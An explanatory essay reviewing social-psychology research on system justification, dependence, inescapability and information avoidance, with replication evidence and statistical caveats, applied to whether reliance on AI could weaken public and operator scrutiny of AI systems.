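# Will dependence on AI systems make people defend them and weaken oversight?

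## What does it mean to depend on a system and to justify it?

System justification is the tendency to see existing arrangements as fair, legitimate and desirable. Social psychologists have studied it since the 1990s, mainly to understand why people put up with governments and economies that serve them badly. Some of their experiments suggest that people approve of a system more when they depend on it or when leaving it would be hard. If the same is true of artificial intelligence (AI), the public, the staff who work with AI systems and the institutions that buy them may question those systems less as they come to depend on them. That could weaken oversight, the arrangements that let people detect faults in an AI system and correct, restrict or stop it.

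### A puzzle about stereotypes

John Jost recalls in *A quarter century of system justification theory* (2019) that the theory grew out of a term paper he wrote for Mahzarin Banaji's doctoral seminar on stereotyping at Yale. Jost and Banaji published a version of it as *The role of stereotyping in system-justification and the production of false consciousness* (1994). The paper addresses why people at the bottom of a social order often share others' low opinion of them, which the psychology of the time explained poorly.

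Psychologists then had two accounts of why people stereotype. The older one, which goes back to the writer Walter Lippmann in 1922, holds that stereotypes protect the self. For example, a rich man who thinks the poor are lazy need not wonder whether he deserves his money. Jost and Banaji call this ego-justification. Henri Tajfel later applied the idea to groups, arguing that people think badly of outsiders to excuse how their own group treats them (group-justification).

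Neither account explains much about why people run down their own group, which seemed to be common. Students at Manchester University, for instance, rated the typical Oxford student as more hard-working and articulate than the typical Manchester student. Jost also re-sorted a published set of laboratory studies by status. In 85 per cent of the low-status groups, members rated the higher-status group more favourably on personal traits, while no high-status group rated the lower-status group more favourably. In the same set of studies, the effect disappeared when the groups were real ones from outside the laboratory. Jost and Banaji suggested that people in real groups may be more guarded about what they say. That is possible, but the missing effect is a difficulty for a theory about real societies.

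To solve this, Jost and Banaji added a third kind of justification, in which people come to treat existing social arrangements as legitimate, "even at the expense of personal and group interest". The idea builds on the Marxist notion of false consciousness, which they define as holding beliefs that are against one's own interest and so help to keep one disadvantaged. They admitted that "system" was vague and meant it to cover families, organisations and governments.

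One of the experiments they relied on suggests that people may justify a social arrangement even when they have no position in it to defend. Curt Hoffman and Nancy Hurst had people read about two invented groups on another planet, one of child raisers and one of city workers. Readers judged the child raisers kinder and more patient, and they stereotyped more when they first had to explain why the two groups did different work. But readers could simply have inferred patience from the job of raising children, without any urge to defend the arrangement.

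In 1994, Jost and Banaji described system justification as "information processing in an ideological environment" and contrasted it with accounts built on individual motives. The claim that people *want* to believe in the system came later, as did direct tests of it. By the time of Jost, Liviatan and colleagues' chapter *System Justification*, the theory was that people play up their system's virtues and play down its vices because doing so eases uncertainty and distress. If so, those who depend on a system most have the most to gain from believing in it, whereas dependence should make no special difference if people simply absorb the beliefs around them. Not everyone accepts that there is a separate motive to believe in the system. *A social identity model of system attitudes (SIMSA)*, by Rubin, Owuamalam and colleagues (2023), offers several explanations without one.

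When people do well out of a system, defending it also defends themselves and their group. These three interests conflict for people who do badly, and Jost and colleagues accept that such people are on average less likely to call the system fair, but add that the pattern sometimes reverses. In an American survey of more than 3,000 people, the respondents with the lowest incomes agreed most strongly that large income differences are necessary to make people work hard. Many later surveys have not found such a reversal.

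### When the tendency grows stronger

Researchers in this field no longer think that people always defend their systems. In *On Social Stability and Social Change*, Kay and Friesen (2011) name four conditions that make people more likely to do so: threat to the system, dependence on it, inability to escape it, and low personal control. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Why Do People Defend Unjust, Inept, and Corrupt Systems?*, Aaron Kay stresses that people who justify the status quo do more than give in to it; they "also come to see it as what should be".

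Threat means an attack on the system or a serious criticism of it. Kay and Friesen give the real-world example of the jump in approval for President George W. Bush, Congress and the police after the attacks of September 11, 2001, though the jump could have had other causes. Jost counts 38 experiments between 2005 and 2017 in which criticizing or threatening a system made people defend it more. Dependence means needing the system for outcomes one cares about. In one experiment, students who felt dependent on their university defended its funding policy. Inescapability is the belief that leaving is impossible or difficult. People who thought they could not emigrate were more likely to attribute their country's pay gap between men and women to innate differences.

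According to compensatory control theory, people need to believe that the world is orderly, and feeling little control over their own lives threatens that belief. They compensate by finding order elsewhere, often in a powerful outside agent such as a government or a god.

In *God and the Government*, Kay and colleagues (2008) ran three experiments that lowered people's sense of control. In two of them, these people believed more strongly in a controlling God, and in the third they defended the political system more strongly. Across 67 countries, people who felt less control over their lives also wanted more government control.

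This may not carry over directly to AI. In Landau, Kay and Whitson's *Compensatory control and the appeal of a structured world* (2015), relying on an outside system is only one way people make up for a lack of control. They can also try to strengthen their own sense of agency, for example, and the outside system has to seem to act on their behalf. A belief in order can also be hostile to whoever is thought to impose it. In *Who needs control?*, Gibbs, Kim and colleagues (2023) describe research in which people with little control were more inclined to believe in conspiracies by powerful groups. Such a person might decide that a few technology companies secretly run everything, which would offer a sense of order without implying approval of the companies. Gibbs and colleagues also note that the great majority of this research comes from Western countries, and argue that low personal control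 may be less threatening where people see agency as belonging to a group.

The list of four also varies. Friesen and colleagues (2019), in *System justification*, replace low personal control with confidence in the system, and Jost adds the belief that a system is old and well established.

### Using, needing and being stuck

The standard definition of dependence comes from the sociologist Richard Emerson's *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962). A's dependence on B rises with how much A cares about goals that B helps A reach, and falls with how easily A can reach them some other way, taking into account what A would have to give up to do so. The power of A over B equals the dependence of B on A, which Emerson writes as P(AB) = D(BA).

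Depending on a system is different from using it, finding it inescapable, or being stuck with it. For example, one resident near a suburban railway line occasionally takes the train into town for a concert but would happily drive if the line closed, so she uses it without depending on it. Her neighbour, a nurse, depends on the line because she cannot drive and her shift starts at six, although with a year's effort she could learn to drive or find work nearby. If she becomes convinced that she will never manage either, the line is also inescapable for her. A retired man across the road never takes the train, but he is stuck with the line because he pays for it through his taxes and cannot sell the house beside it.

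Emerson's formula counts the difficulty of leaving as part of dependence. The psychologists treat the two separately, because it is possible to remind people how much they need something without mentioning whether they can leave it. By inescapability they mean a person's belief that they can't leave, and the nurse could be wrong about that. With AI, the most common confusion will probably be between use and dependence. Survey questions about how often people open a chatbot measure use, and many daily users may, like the concert-goer, use it without depending on it.

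Emerson also saw that a dependent person can respond in different ways. She can change her values so that the other side's demands hurt less, which he called cost reduction. This leaves the balance of power unchanged and is close to what psychologists call rationalization, judging something differently because one is stuck with it. She can also change the balance by caring less about what the other side provides, looking for it elsewhere, or banding together with others in the same position. Emerson thought that predicting which of these balancing moves people would make required knowing the details of the case. Justifying the system is therefore one of several possible responses to dependence.

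### Three links

Scrutiny of AI takes two easily confused forms. Public scrutiny is citizens' willingness to learn about AI systems, criticise them and demand rules for them. Operator scrutiny is the checking, correcting and reporting done by people who work with an AI system or supervise it. A benefits officer may want strict AI laws and still approve most of the office software's recommendations after only half reading them. The two forms can also weaken for different reasons. An operator may stop checking because the system is nearly always right and their attention drifts, even if they have no view on whether the system is legitimate. System justification is a theory of attitudes, so it applies most directly to public scrutiny.

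The worry that dependence on AI will weaken oversight combines three claims that each need separate evidence: dependence raises approval, approval lowers scrutiny, and lower scrutiny weakens oversight.

The first link in the chain has the most research behind it. Jojanneke van der Toorn, in *The legitimation of inequality*, reports that in education, politics and law, people who depended more on an authority also trusted it and deferred to it more. Shepherd and Kay (2012), in *On the Perpetuation of Ignorance*, argue that people find it uncomfortable to criticise what they need, though they acknowledge that common sense suggests the opposite, that people should watch an authority more closely when its decisions affect them. The chain continues past this link only if the discomfort is stronger than the ordinary wish to protect oneself, and it may not always be.

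Shepherd and Kay also provide some of the best evidence on the second link. In their five studies, people who felt ignorant about an issue such as energy or the economy felt more dependent on the government, trusted it more, and then preferred not to learn about the issue if the news was bad or might be. *Antecedents and Consequences of System-Justifying Ideologies* (Jost and Hunyady, 2005) also connects system-justifying beliefs with weaker support for social change. But people who avoid bad news don't necessarily oppose inspections. Many people who trust their hospital are glad that somebody inspects it, and people could similarly approve of AI and support AI laws.

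The third link depends on the kind of scrutiny. If a system's only oversight is an employee reading its output, that oversight ends when the employee stops reading. Public scrutiny acts less directly, through elections, newspapers and legislatures, and rules already in force can last for years with little public attention. Oversight can also weaken while the public is paying close attention, for instance because a regulator has no money.

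Even if studies find a respectable correlation at each link in the chain from dependence to weaker oversight, the overall effect on oversight can easily be negligible. As an invented example, suppose the chain has three links, each with a correlation of 0.3 (where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), and each step acts only through the one before it. The correlation between the two ends is then 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 0.03, which would be very hard to detect in practice.

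### Reading the experiments

Effect size d is the difference between two group averages, measured in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely individual answers spread. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In the first of Shepherd and Kay's studies, 48 students read about two obscure kinds of fusion power in either plain language or jargon. On a nine-point scale of how well they understood, the plain-language group averaged 5.24 and the jargon group 3.28. The gap is 1.96 points and the standard deviation was about 1.7, so d is 1.18. This large effect only confirms that jargon confuses people, and effects on attitudes are usually much smaller.

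Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. With 48 people in two equal groups, the chance of detecting a medium effect is about 40 per cent. Raising it to the usual 80 per cent takes about 128 people. Statistically significant results from small studies also tend to overestimate the effect, because only an unusually large result will reach significance.

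Preregistration means that researchers publicly commit to their methods and analysis before they collect data, so they cannot pick the most favorable analysis afterwards. The practice became common in psychology only in the mid-2010s, some years after Kay and others ran the original experiments on dependence.

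## What did the experiments on dependence and costly exit find?

Most of the evidence that dependence raises approval comes from five papers published between 2009 and 2015, each co-authored by Aaron Kay or John Jost. Researchers cannot easily change how much a student really depends on her government, so in most of these experiments they changed how dependent or stuck people felt, often with a paragraph of text. They then asked what people thought of something the institution had done.

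### The same policy from two sources

Kay, Gaucher and colleagues (2009), in *Inequality, discrimination, and the power of the status quo*, led some students to feel dependent on their university and others to feel dependent on the government, then asked for their opinions of a funding policy. According to the Association for Psychological Science, students who felt dependent on the university defended the policy when it came from the university and disapproved of it when it came from the government. Students who felt dependent on the government did the reverse. Shepherd and Kay summarise a further experiment in which feeling dependent also made people more willing to defend the demographic make-up of their governing body.

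Kay and colleagues found that students approved of the funding policy when it came from the institution they felt dependent on, but not when it came from the other one. This match between dependence and approval is the most informative part of the result. If the study had shown only that students who felt dependent on their university liked its policy, reading about dependence might simply have put them in an agreeable mood or inclined them to defer to anybody in charge. Either would have raised approval of the policy no matter who had made it. The policy was also the same in both cases, so its merits can't explain the difference.

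One rival explanation remains. To make a student feel that she depends on her university, an experimenter more or less has to point out how much the university does for her. She might infer that an institution with so many responsibilities is probably competent, and give its funding policy the benefit of the doubt. She could make that inference without any wish to believe in the university.

These experiments tested only whether dependence leads to approval, since the students had no opportunity to check or ignore anything. If dependence on AI works in the same way, a programmer who can't do her job without one company's model should become more forgiving of that model and perhaps of the company that makes or runs it. Her opinion of rival models, or of AI in general, need not change, so a survey with questions only about "AI" could miss the effect entirely.

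Kay and colleagues called it injunctification when people come to see the status quo as the most desirable state of affairs. What people defend then depends on what they believe the status quo to be. Friesen (2009), in *Women and (dis)interest in government*, tested this on 64 female undergraduates. Friesen strengthened the motive to justify the system in some of them, and gave them information suggesting that there were either many or few women in federal politics. Students whose motive was strengthened and who read that there were many women had more egalitarian attitudes than the rest. In a second study, of 90 female undergraduates, those whose motive was strengthened and who read that there would soon be many women in politics took more interest in politics.

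So the tendency can favour equality if people think equality is how things are. It might also favour oversight, because people inclined to defend current arrangements could defend outside inspection of AI systems if it were already routine.

### Reading that it is hard to leave

*Restricted Emigration, System Inescapability, and Defense of the Status Quo* (2010), by Kristin Laurin, Steven Shepherd and Kay, reports three experiments on people who felt unable to leave a system, as opposed to people who felt they needed it. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Who Cannot Escape a System Are Likely to Defend the Status Quo* describes one of them, in which 28 Canadian women read that moving out of Canada would become either easier or harder over the next few years. They then read about inequality between the sexes in Canada, including that men's starting salaries were 20 per cent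 higher than women's. The women who had read that leaving would become harder were less likely to put the inequality down to a problem with their country.

Laurin's master's thesis, *Perceptions of Inevitability and the Motivated Rationalization of Social Inequality* (2008), gives detailed figures for what appears to be the same experiment. The women rated two explanations of the inequality on nine-point scales, "genuine differences between men and women" and unfairness in Canadian society. Women who had read that Canada was hard to leave rated genuine differences at 5.23 on average, against 3.07 for women who had read that it was easy to leave. The effect size (d) was about 1.0, although with 14 women in each group only a large difference could have reached statistical significance. The first group also rated unfairness lower, at 5.15 against 6.43, but this difference was not statistically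 significant.

Laurin then used a mediation analysis to test whether the text had worked by making women feel stuck. This analysis checks whether an effect shrinks after accounting for a possible step between cause and outcome, in this case how hard each woman thought it would be to move abroad in the next ten years. Once Laurin included it, the standardized effect of the text on the "genuine differences" rating fell from 0.46 to 0.29 and was no longer significant. Women who thought leaving would be harder also tended to attribute the inequality more to genuine differences.

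Her thesis also includes 26 men. They believed the text too, rating the difficulty of leaving at 5.07 if they had read that it was hard and 2.50 if they had read that it was easy. But the text did not change how they explained women's lower pay, and the difference between its effect on men and its effect on women was statistically significant. Laurin's explanation is that a disadvantage that falls on women does not threaten men, so men have no need to rationalize it. If she is right, people rationalize faults that could hurt them but still recognize faults that only hurt others. That would be bad for oversight, because the people at risk from a fault are often the first to notice it.

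Laurin then tested whether the women had simply made an inference about Canada, based for instance on a belief that countries which are hard to leave tend to be fairer. In this experiment, 62 Canadian women read that either Canada or Germany was becoming harder to leave, then explained a gap between men's and women's finances in one of the two countries. Such a belief should have made them easier on Germany after they read that Germany was hard to leave, but they were not. When they explained the Canadian gap, however, women who had read that Canada was hard to leave rated unfairness as an explanation at 5.50, against 6.75 for women who had read the same about Germany. They also rated genuine differences higher, at 5.35 against 4.36, but this difference was not statistically significant.

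The Association for Psychological Science's *No Exit* also reports the German comparison among the published findings. The comparison shows that people excuse their own system and no other when the system is inescapable, much as the matching policies did for dependence. Canadian women might have dismissed the claim about Germany because they found it hard to believe, but Laurin replies that the men in the other experiment believed what they read about Canada and still didn't excuse the inequality.

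In the 2010 paper, the defence extended to matters unrelated to emigration, mainly the pay gap. An earlier experiment in the thesis covered a more distant topic, support for community programmes. Thirty-five Canadians read that leaving the country would become harder or easier. They then rated whether they would vote to fund, volunteer for or give money to six programmes, such as a soup kitchen, a crisis hotline and tutoring for disadvantaged children. On a seven-point scale, average support was 5.35 among those who read that leaving would be harder and 6.00 among those who read that it would be easier.

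Laurin counts lower support as a sign of system justification, because backing a soup kitchen means admitting that people in Canada go hungry. This measure is rather loose, since a person can think her country unfair and still not want to volunteer. Laurin's pilot tests did rule out two simple explanations: the text changed neither people's moods nor how strongly they identified with Canada. The result is interesting for oversight because it concerns willingness to fix problems, but even the lower average was well towards the supportive end of the scale.

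A similar experiment in the thesis, with 43 people, is hard to use because the results and discussion sections contradict each other. Laurin varied whether people read that the number of women running Canadian companies would change or stay the same. Those who read that it would stay the same supported the community programmes more according to the results section, but less according to the discussion section.

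The third published experiment found a similar effect with the participants' own university and a different measure of defence. According to Shepherd and Kay, people reminded of how hard a system was to leave became more forgiving of its faults and more critical of those who criticised it. Of the 2010 paper's findings, this reaction to critics comes closest to showing the link from approval to lower scrutiny. A woman who excuses her country's pay gap has stopped complaining about it herself, but if she also criticises people who do complain, she makes it harder for them to continue.

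### Authorities and supervisors

People may regard an authority as legitimate because it treats them fairly, or because it gives them what they want. In *More than fair* (2011), van der Toorn, Tom Tyler and John Jost found across five studies that dependence on the authority is a further reason. Three of the studies were surveys, which found that people in schools, politics and the law trust and defer to the authorities they depend on. Surveys of this kind can't establish whether the dependence came before the trust and deference.

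The other two studies were experiments in which researchers assigned people to depend more or less on an authority. People in the high-dependence condition thought the authority more legitimate and complied more readily with its additional requests. They also judged their outcomes more favourable, even though the outcomes were identical in both conditions. A mediation analysis suggested that they did so because they saw the authority as more legitimate.

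Most of this evidence concerns whether dependence leads to approval, though the finding on compliance with extra requests goes a little further. The finding about identical outcomes could matter most for oversight. If a person rates a result more highly because she needs whoever produced it, her satisfaction is a poor guide to its quality. A translator who can no longer meet her deadlines without a machine translation system might accept a clumsy paragraph that a less dependent colleague would rewrite. It is less clear whether she would also overlook a plain error, such as a wrong date, because how favourable an outcome seems is partly a matter of opinion and a date is not.

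Dependence in these experiments lasted only as long as the session. Van der Toorn, Feinberg and colleagues (2015), in *A sense of powerlessness fosters system justification*, began with employees' real dependence on their jobs. In a nationally representative sample of American employees, those who depended more on their job financially also saw their supervisor as more legitimate. This again links dependence to approval, but only as a correlation. Approval could also lead to dependence, since an employee who respects her boss may turn down other offers, take out a mortgage based on her salary, and so become more dependent on the job. The finding also doesn't show whether employees who can't change jobs report fewer problems.

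The remaining four studies in the 2015 paper examined a general sense of powerlessness. People who felt more powerless saw the economic system as more legitimate. In two experiments, van der Toorn and colleagues prompted feelings of powerlessness, and people then became more willing to justify the social system, even when given explanations of race, class and gender disparities that challenged it.

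The last study compared people who felt powerless with a baseline. This is useful because a difference between people who feel powerless and people who feel powerful could arise entirely from the powerful becoming more critical. Compared with the baseline, feeling powerless led people to see government authorities as more legitimate.

Powerlessness is broader than dependence, however. A wealthy retired man may feel he has no influence over national politics yet need little from the government. These four studies therefore support the idea that powerlessness encourages approval, but they provide less evidence about what happens when somebody needs one particular system.

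### From a complex issue to avoided news

Shepherd and Kay then asked whether people who trust an institution also stop looking at what it does. In their account, a confusing issue makes people feel dependent on the institution, so they come to trust it and then avoid information that might disturb that trust.

In the first experiment, which used plain and jargon-filled accounts of fusion power, the 48 students also rated how much they trusted Canada's energy agencies to manage each technology. Those who had read the jargon trusted the agencies more, averaging 6.31 against 5.39 on a nine-point scale (d = 0.61). Shepherd and Kay observe that one would expect the opposite, since a complicated technology is harder to manage well. But the students may just have assumed that clever people were doing such technical work. The experiment connects complexity with approval but leaves out dependence,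 the step between them.

The second experiment added that step. Forty-six students read either a simple or a complex description of cellulosic biofuel, a fuel made from plant matter. They then rated how well pictures of two characters, labelled "public" and "government", represented the relationship between the two. Students who had read the complex description gave higher ratings to pictures that showed dependence (5.13 against 4.28, d = 0.68), but not to pictures that showed affection or equality. They also trusted the government more to manage the fuel (5.37 against 4.53).

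Shepherd and Kay also told these students that politicians had the final say over energy policy, with scientists only advising them. The students who had read the complex description objected less to this arrangement, rating it 4.17 on average on a nine-point scale, compared with 3.37 for the others. This counts against the idea that the jargon had simply impressed them with the expertise involved, because they should then have wanted the scientists to decide. But both averages were below the middle of the scale, so both groups leaned against leaving energy policy to politicians.

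The mediation analysis in this experiment supports the link from dependence to approval. Felt dependence accounted for part of the effect of complexity on trust, though the 95 per cent confidence interval for that part (0.03 to 0.31) only narrowly excludes zero. Shepherd and Kay randomly assigned the descriptions but not how dependent each student felt, so some students may have both felt more dependent and trusted the government more for an unmeasured reason, such as a generally favourable view of government.

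In the third experiment, 163 Americans rated how complex they found the management of energy resources. They then read that the United States had either 40 or 240 years of recoverable oil left, and rated how much they wanted to avoid learning about the problem. Among those who read that 40 years of oil remained, people who found the subject more complex were more inclined to avoid it, with a standardized coefficient of 0.41. Among those who read 240 years, the coefficient was 0.12 and not statistically significant. The difference between the two coefficients only just reached significance.

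Shepherd and Kay see this as a sign of self-protection, because people who were only bored by a difficult subject should avoid it just as much when the problem is remote. It does look like self-protection, but perhaps not of the government's reputation. An imminent oil shortage is frightening, and people who find energy policy overwhelming may also dislike frightening news. The experiment bears on avoidance, the last step in the sequence, but it didn't measure dependence or trust, so it can't show that approval lowered scrutiny.

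The fourth experiment came closest to measuring behavior. In early 2011, 197 Americans read either a plain account of the economy from a blog or a book chapter that treated the economy as a complex, nonlinear system. They then saw the titles of nine articles and rated how much they would like to read each one, believing that their ratings would help decide which article they had to read. Three titles indicated good news, three indicated bad news and three were vague.

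Among people who read the plain account, those who felt most affected by the recession were the most interested in reading all three kinds of article. Among people who read the complex account, those who felt most affected still wanted to read the good news, but were no more interested than anyone else in the bad news or the vague articles. Complexity therefore made the people who felt most affected less willing to read anything that might be bad, while it made those who felt little affected more interested in the bad news.

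The affected readers may have been protecting their faith in the government, or only their mood. Before the experiment, Shepherd and Kay asked 62 other people how much each title seemed to challenge the idea that the government could manage the economy. On a nine-point scale, the bad-news titles scored 4.80, the vague ones 3.46 and the good-news ones 3.03. Avoiding the bad-news titles proves little by itself, because bad news about the economy is also depressing. The vague titles are a better test, because people rated their tone as neutral and the affected readers still avoided them. But the vague titles seemed to challenge that idea only slightly more than the good-news ones did, so this is modest evidence that readers were protecting their faith in the government.

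Only the fifth experiment measured every step. In the spring of 2010, 58 Canadians read one of the same two texts about the economy. Shepherd and Kay then listed 18 things a person might do to get through a recession, such as growing vegetables or walking dogs for money, and asked the participants which ones they could do themselves. Readers of the complex text ticked 5.07 items on average, against 7.23 for the others, which Shepherd and Kay took as a measure of helplessness. They also felt more dependent on the government (4.83 against 3.64) and trusted it more to manage the economy (4.94 against 3.66, d = 0.75). They were more inclined to avoid news of the economy, scoring 3.12 against 2.40 on a seven-point scale (d = 0.72).

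This is the only experiment that tests both the link from dependence to approval and the link from approval to lower scrutiny. A statistical model with the steps in the proposed order fitted the answers better than models with two other orders, and the path from dependence through trust to avoidance was significant, but 58 people is a small sample for such a model. Trust also predicted avoidance only among people who had read the complex text. The experiment measured avoidance by whether people agreed with statements such as one about turning "a blind eye", not by whether they turned down an actual article. Both groups disagreed with such statements on average. Those who had read the complex text disagreed slightly less strongly, but most of them apparently still wanted to know the worst.

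Shepherd and Kay suggest that the process could reinforce itself, since people who avoid a subject stay ignorant of it and so remain dependent, but they had no measurements over time to test this. Neither they nor the researchers behind the other four papers examined whether an institution gets away with more once people stop watching it. These experiments therefore provide no evidence that lower scrutiny leads to weaker oversight.

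In the two energy experiments, the technology's complexity raised people's trust in the government agencies that would manage it. Shepherd and Kay did not ask whether people also thought better of fusion or biofuel. AI is also hard to understand. A person who finds it bewildering might depend on the government to control it, trust the government to do so, and skip articles suggesting that the government is failing. She would then pay little attention to how well AI is regulated, even if she disliked AI and distrusted the companies that make it.

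## Have these findings held up?

The largest experiment on dependence found a small effect in the opposite direction to the one system justification theory predicts. Most attempts to replicate several related experiments have also failed. Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the central experiments, which are Kay and colleagues' on funding policies and Laurin, Shepherd and Kay's on emigration.

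### A flood in five countries

Mazepus and van Leeuwen (2019), in *Fairness matters when responding to disasters*, asked 2,677 students in the Netherlands, France, Poland, Ukraine and Russia to imagine that a flood had hit their region. Each student read one of 16 versions of the story. In half, the flood had damaged the family's house and left them short of food, so they needed the government's help. In the other half, the house was fine and the family had lost only a car they used at weekends. The versions also varied in whether the student received aid, whether officials listened to the victims before deciding, and whether the government helped everyone in need or left out farmers who had lost their crops.

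The students then rated seven statements about the government on a seven-point scale, such as whether they would trust it and whether they would protest against its decision. Legitimacy averaged 3.74 among students whose families depended on the government and 3.97 among the others. The difference is small (about d = −0.18), but with so many participants it is unlikely to be due to chance. The other three factors had larger effects, all positive. Receiving aid raised legitimacy by 0.45 points, a hearing for the victims by 0.62 and a fair distribution by 0.90.

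Dependence lowered legitimacy in the Netherlands, Ukraine and Russia but made no difference in France and Poland. It did so only when the government gave the student nothing. Among students who received aid, dependence did not affect how they viewed the government. If people react to AI in the same way, someone who depends on an AI system will judge it more harshly than a casual user would when it fails, but no more favorably when it works.

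However, a flaw in the story could have produced this pattern. Mazepus and van Leeuwen point out that some students may have expected an insurance company to pay for the car. Those students would hardly blame the government for refusing to replace it, whereas most people would blame a government that left a family without food. The dependent family had also suffered more, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of needing the government from the effect of being badly hurt.

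The students also only imagined being dependent. According to the theory, people justify a system because doing so eases a real discomfort, which an invented flood may not cause. In the emigration experiments, Canadians were at least told something about their own country. The flood story also did not mention leaving, so the results don't show whether being unable to leave a system makes people defend it.

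### Repeats of related experiments

Most of the failed replications tested the threat hypothesis, the idea that people defend a system more after reading criticism of it. In 2005, Kay, Jost and Young had 56 people read that American society was either declining or doing well. Those who read about decline rated obese people as lazier but also as more sociable. The reasoning is that society looks fairer if people are to blame for their troubles or have virtues that make up for them.

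In *Examining the impact of system threat on evaluation of the poor*, Kakimoto and Kitamura (2025) tested the same idea in two preregistered online experiments in Japan, asking about poor people instead of obese people. They put the two original effects at about d = 0.64 and 0.47. In their first experiment, 228 people read either an article headed "Japan is stuck in the past" or a favourable one. Readers easily recognised the first article as critical, but it did not significantly change how lazy, incompetent, honest or kind they thought the poor were (all effects were 0.14 or smaller). In the second, 230 people took a timed test of how readily they associated poor people with good or bad words, and the two groups again scored almost the same (d = 0.02).

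These experiments changed the target, so they were not exact repeats. In 2026, Kakimoto, Tsukamura and colleagues published *Is the System Threat Paradigm Effective in Japan?*, which went back to the first of the 2005 experiments. They used a Bayesian analysis, which can distinguish evidence that an effect is absent from a lack of evidence. The predicted effects were absent in both of the new experiments, according to the entry on *Victim Derogation and Victim Enhancement as Alternate Routes to System Justification* in the online atlas of replications kept by FORRT, an organisation that promotes reproducible research.

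Another finding about threat has not held up either. *Loving Those Who Justify Inequality* (Lau, Kay and Spencer, 2008) reported that Canadian men who read that their society was deteriorating became more attracted to women who fitted traditional stereotypes. FORRT's entry on the paper lists two failed replications, one from a large 2015 project on the reproducibility of psychology and one from a collection of student projects that Boyce and colleagues published in 2023.

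The other finding, by Cutright and colleagues (2011), was that threatened people prefer their own country's products. Baskin and colleagues tested this in 2019 by offering 497 people a choice between a national and an international T-shirt, and found no sign of the predicted effect (p = 0.818), according to FORRT's entry on *When Your World Must Be Defended*. This is weaker evidence than the other failed replications because the prediction was a three-way interaction, in which the effect of one factor depends on two others, and such interactions take very large samples to detect. The standard error was more than four times the estimate, so Baskin and colleagues could have missed a moderate effect.

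Jost treats defensive reactions to threat as one of five lines of evidence that people are motivated to believe in the system, and all three original papers are on his list of 38 threat experiments. Several other experiments on the list use the same method, an article about a society in decline, and one of them is in the same 2009 paper as the experiments on funding policies. These failures don't refute the rest of the list, but they make it less convincing.

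A large preregistered replication also failed to support compensatory control theory. It repeated one of the experiments on belief in a controlling God, with Dutch and American participants, and found that lowering people's sense of control did not strengthen that belief.

One replication involved dependence, but only indirectly. Feygina and colleagues (2010) reported that people who prefer the status quo (those high in system justification) become more willing to protect the environment if they read that doing so preserves their way of life. Kim, Stanley and colleagues (2024) tested this again in *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment*, a preregistered study of 567 people. They made participants feel dependent on their country, then showed them either the message about preserving a way of life or a control message. The message did not affect the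 relation between system justification and environmental intentions, but it did affect the relation between system justification and signing petitions.

Kim and colleagues also added a group that read no message. In this group, people who justified the system more had weaker environmental intentions. Kim and colleagues suggest that both original conditions may have weakened this relation, and that a message about dependence could reduce the otherwise high commitment of people who oppose the status quo. If so, reminding critics how much they need a system might make them less active, which would support the link from dependence to lower scrutiny. But Kim and colleagues did not design the study to test this possibility.

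The lack of direct replications of the 2009 and 2010 experiments does not count against them, because psychologists repeat only a small share of published experiments. Some failed replications are also never published. FORRT's *Has this study been replicated?* covers more than 4,400 original findings but warns that its coverage is incomplete. In its entry on *A Replication of System-Threat Paradigm in Japan*, FORRT also notes that a missing record is not evidence of failure. Without direct replications, the credibility of these central experiments depends partly on how well they were designed and how many people took part.

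### What a small experiment can detect

Shepherd and Kay's first experiment had 48 students, about 24 per group, and the students who read jargon trusted the energy agencies more (d = 0.61). If many teams repeated it with groups of the same size, their estimates of d would vary around the true value because each team would test different people. The standard deviation of those estimates would be about √(2/24), or 0.29. An estimate has to be roughly twice that far from zero, or about 0.58, to be statistically significant.

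If the true effect is 0.61, as Shepherd and Kay found, about 55 per cent of estimates will exceed 0.58 and reach significance. Almost half of the repeats would therefore fail even though the effect is real. If the true effect is 0.2, an estimate must be nearly three times too large to reach significance. Only about 10 per cent will do so, and all of those will greatly exaggerate the effect.

Detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations with 80 per cent power takes about 390 people per group. Laurin had 14 women per group in her emigration experiment, while Mazepus and van Leeuwen had more than 1,300 students on each side of their comparison. The Japanese experiments on attitudes to the poor had about 115 people per group, which is plenty to detect an effect of 0.5 but gives only about a one in three chance of detecting an effect of 0.2. They are therefore good evidence against an effect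 as large as the original ones, but weak evidence against a small one.

Another way to judge a set of studies is to look at how their p-values are distributed. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real effect, and by convention a result is significant if p is below .05. When an effect is real and studies have 80 per cent power, about three quarters of the significant p-values should be below .01, and only about one in thirty should be between .04 and .05. When there is no effect, p-values are spread evenly, so about one in five of the significant ones should be between .04 and .05.

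Neither case produces a cluster of p-values just under .05. Such a cluster suggests that researchers tried several analyses, perhaps dropping a few participants or adding a control variable, and reported whichever one fell below .05. They can do this innocently, since each choice may look reasonable at the time.

The published effect sizes can be used for a rough check of the dependence experiments. Assuming equal groups, p was about .04 for trust in the first experiment by Shepherd and Kay, and about .03 for felt dependence in their second. In their fifth, p was below .01 for both trust and avoidance. For the 28 women in Laurin's experiment, p was about .01. These values are not suspiciously clustered near .05, but four experiments are far too few to establish a pattern.

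All five of Shepherd and Kay's experiments produced significant results, which is a little surprising. Five independent experiments that each had a 55 per cent chance of detecting a real effect would all succeed only about 5 per cent of the time. Two of the five had larger samples, but they tested interactions, which are harder to detect.

### A classic finding in 39 laboratories

Research on cognitive dissonance, a neighbouring field, shows how much a well-known effect can shrink. Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of holding inconsistent thoughts, which people are thought to relieve by changing one of them. System justification theorists borrowed this idea to explain why disadvantaged people might defend a system that treats them badly.

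In the usual test of dissonance, students write in favour of a policy they oppose, such as higher tuition fees. Students who feel free to refuse can't tell themselves that they had to do it, so they should come to like the policy more than students who follow instructions. Croyle and Cooper found a very large effect of this kind in 1983 (d = 2.40), with just 30 participants.

In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) ran a modified version of the experiment with 4,898 students in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. Students who were reminded of their freedom felt freer to refuse, with an average rating of 6.50 on a nine-point scale, against 4.44 for those who weren't reminded. But they didn't like the policy any more than the others did (d = −0.03). Both groups ended up more favourable to the policy than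 students who wrote about something else (d = 0.26).

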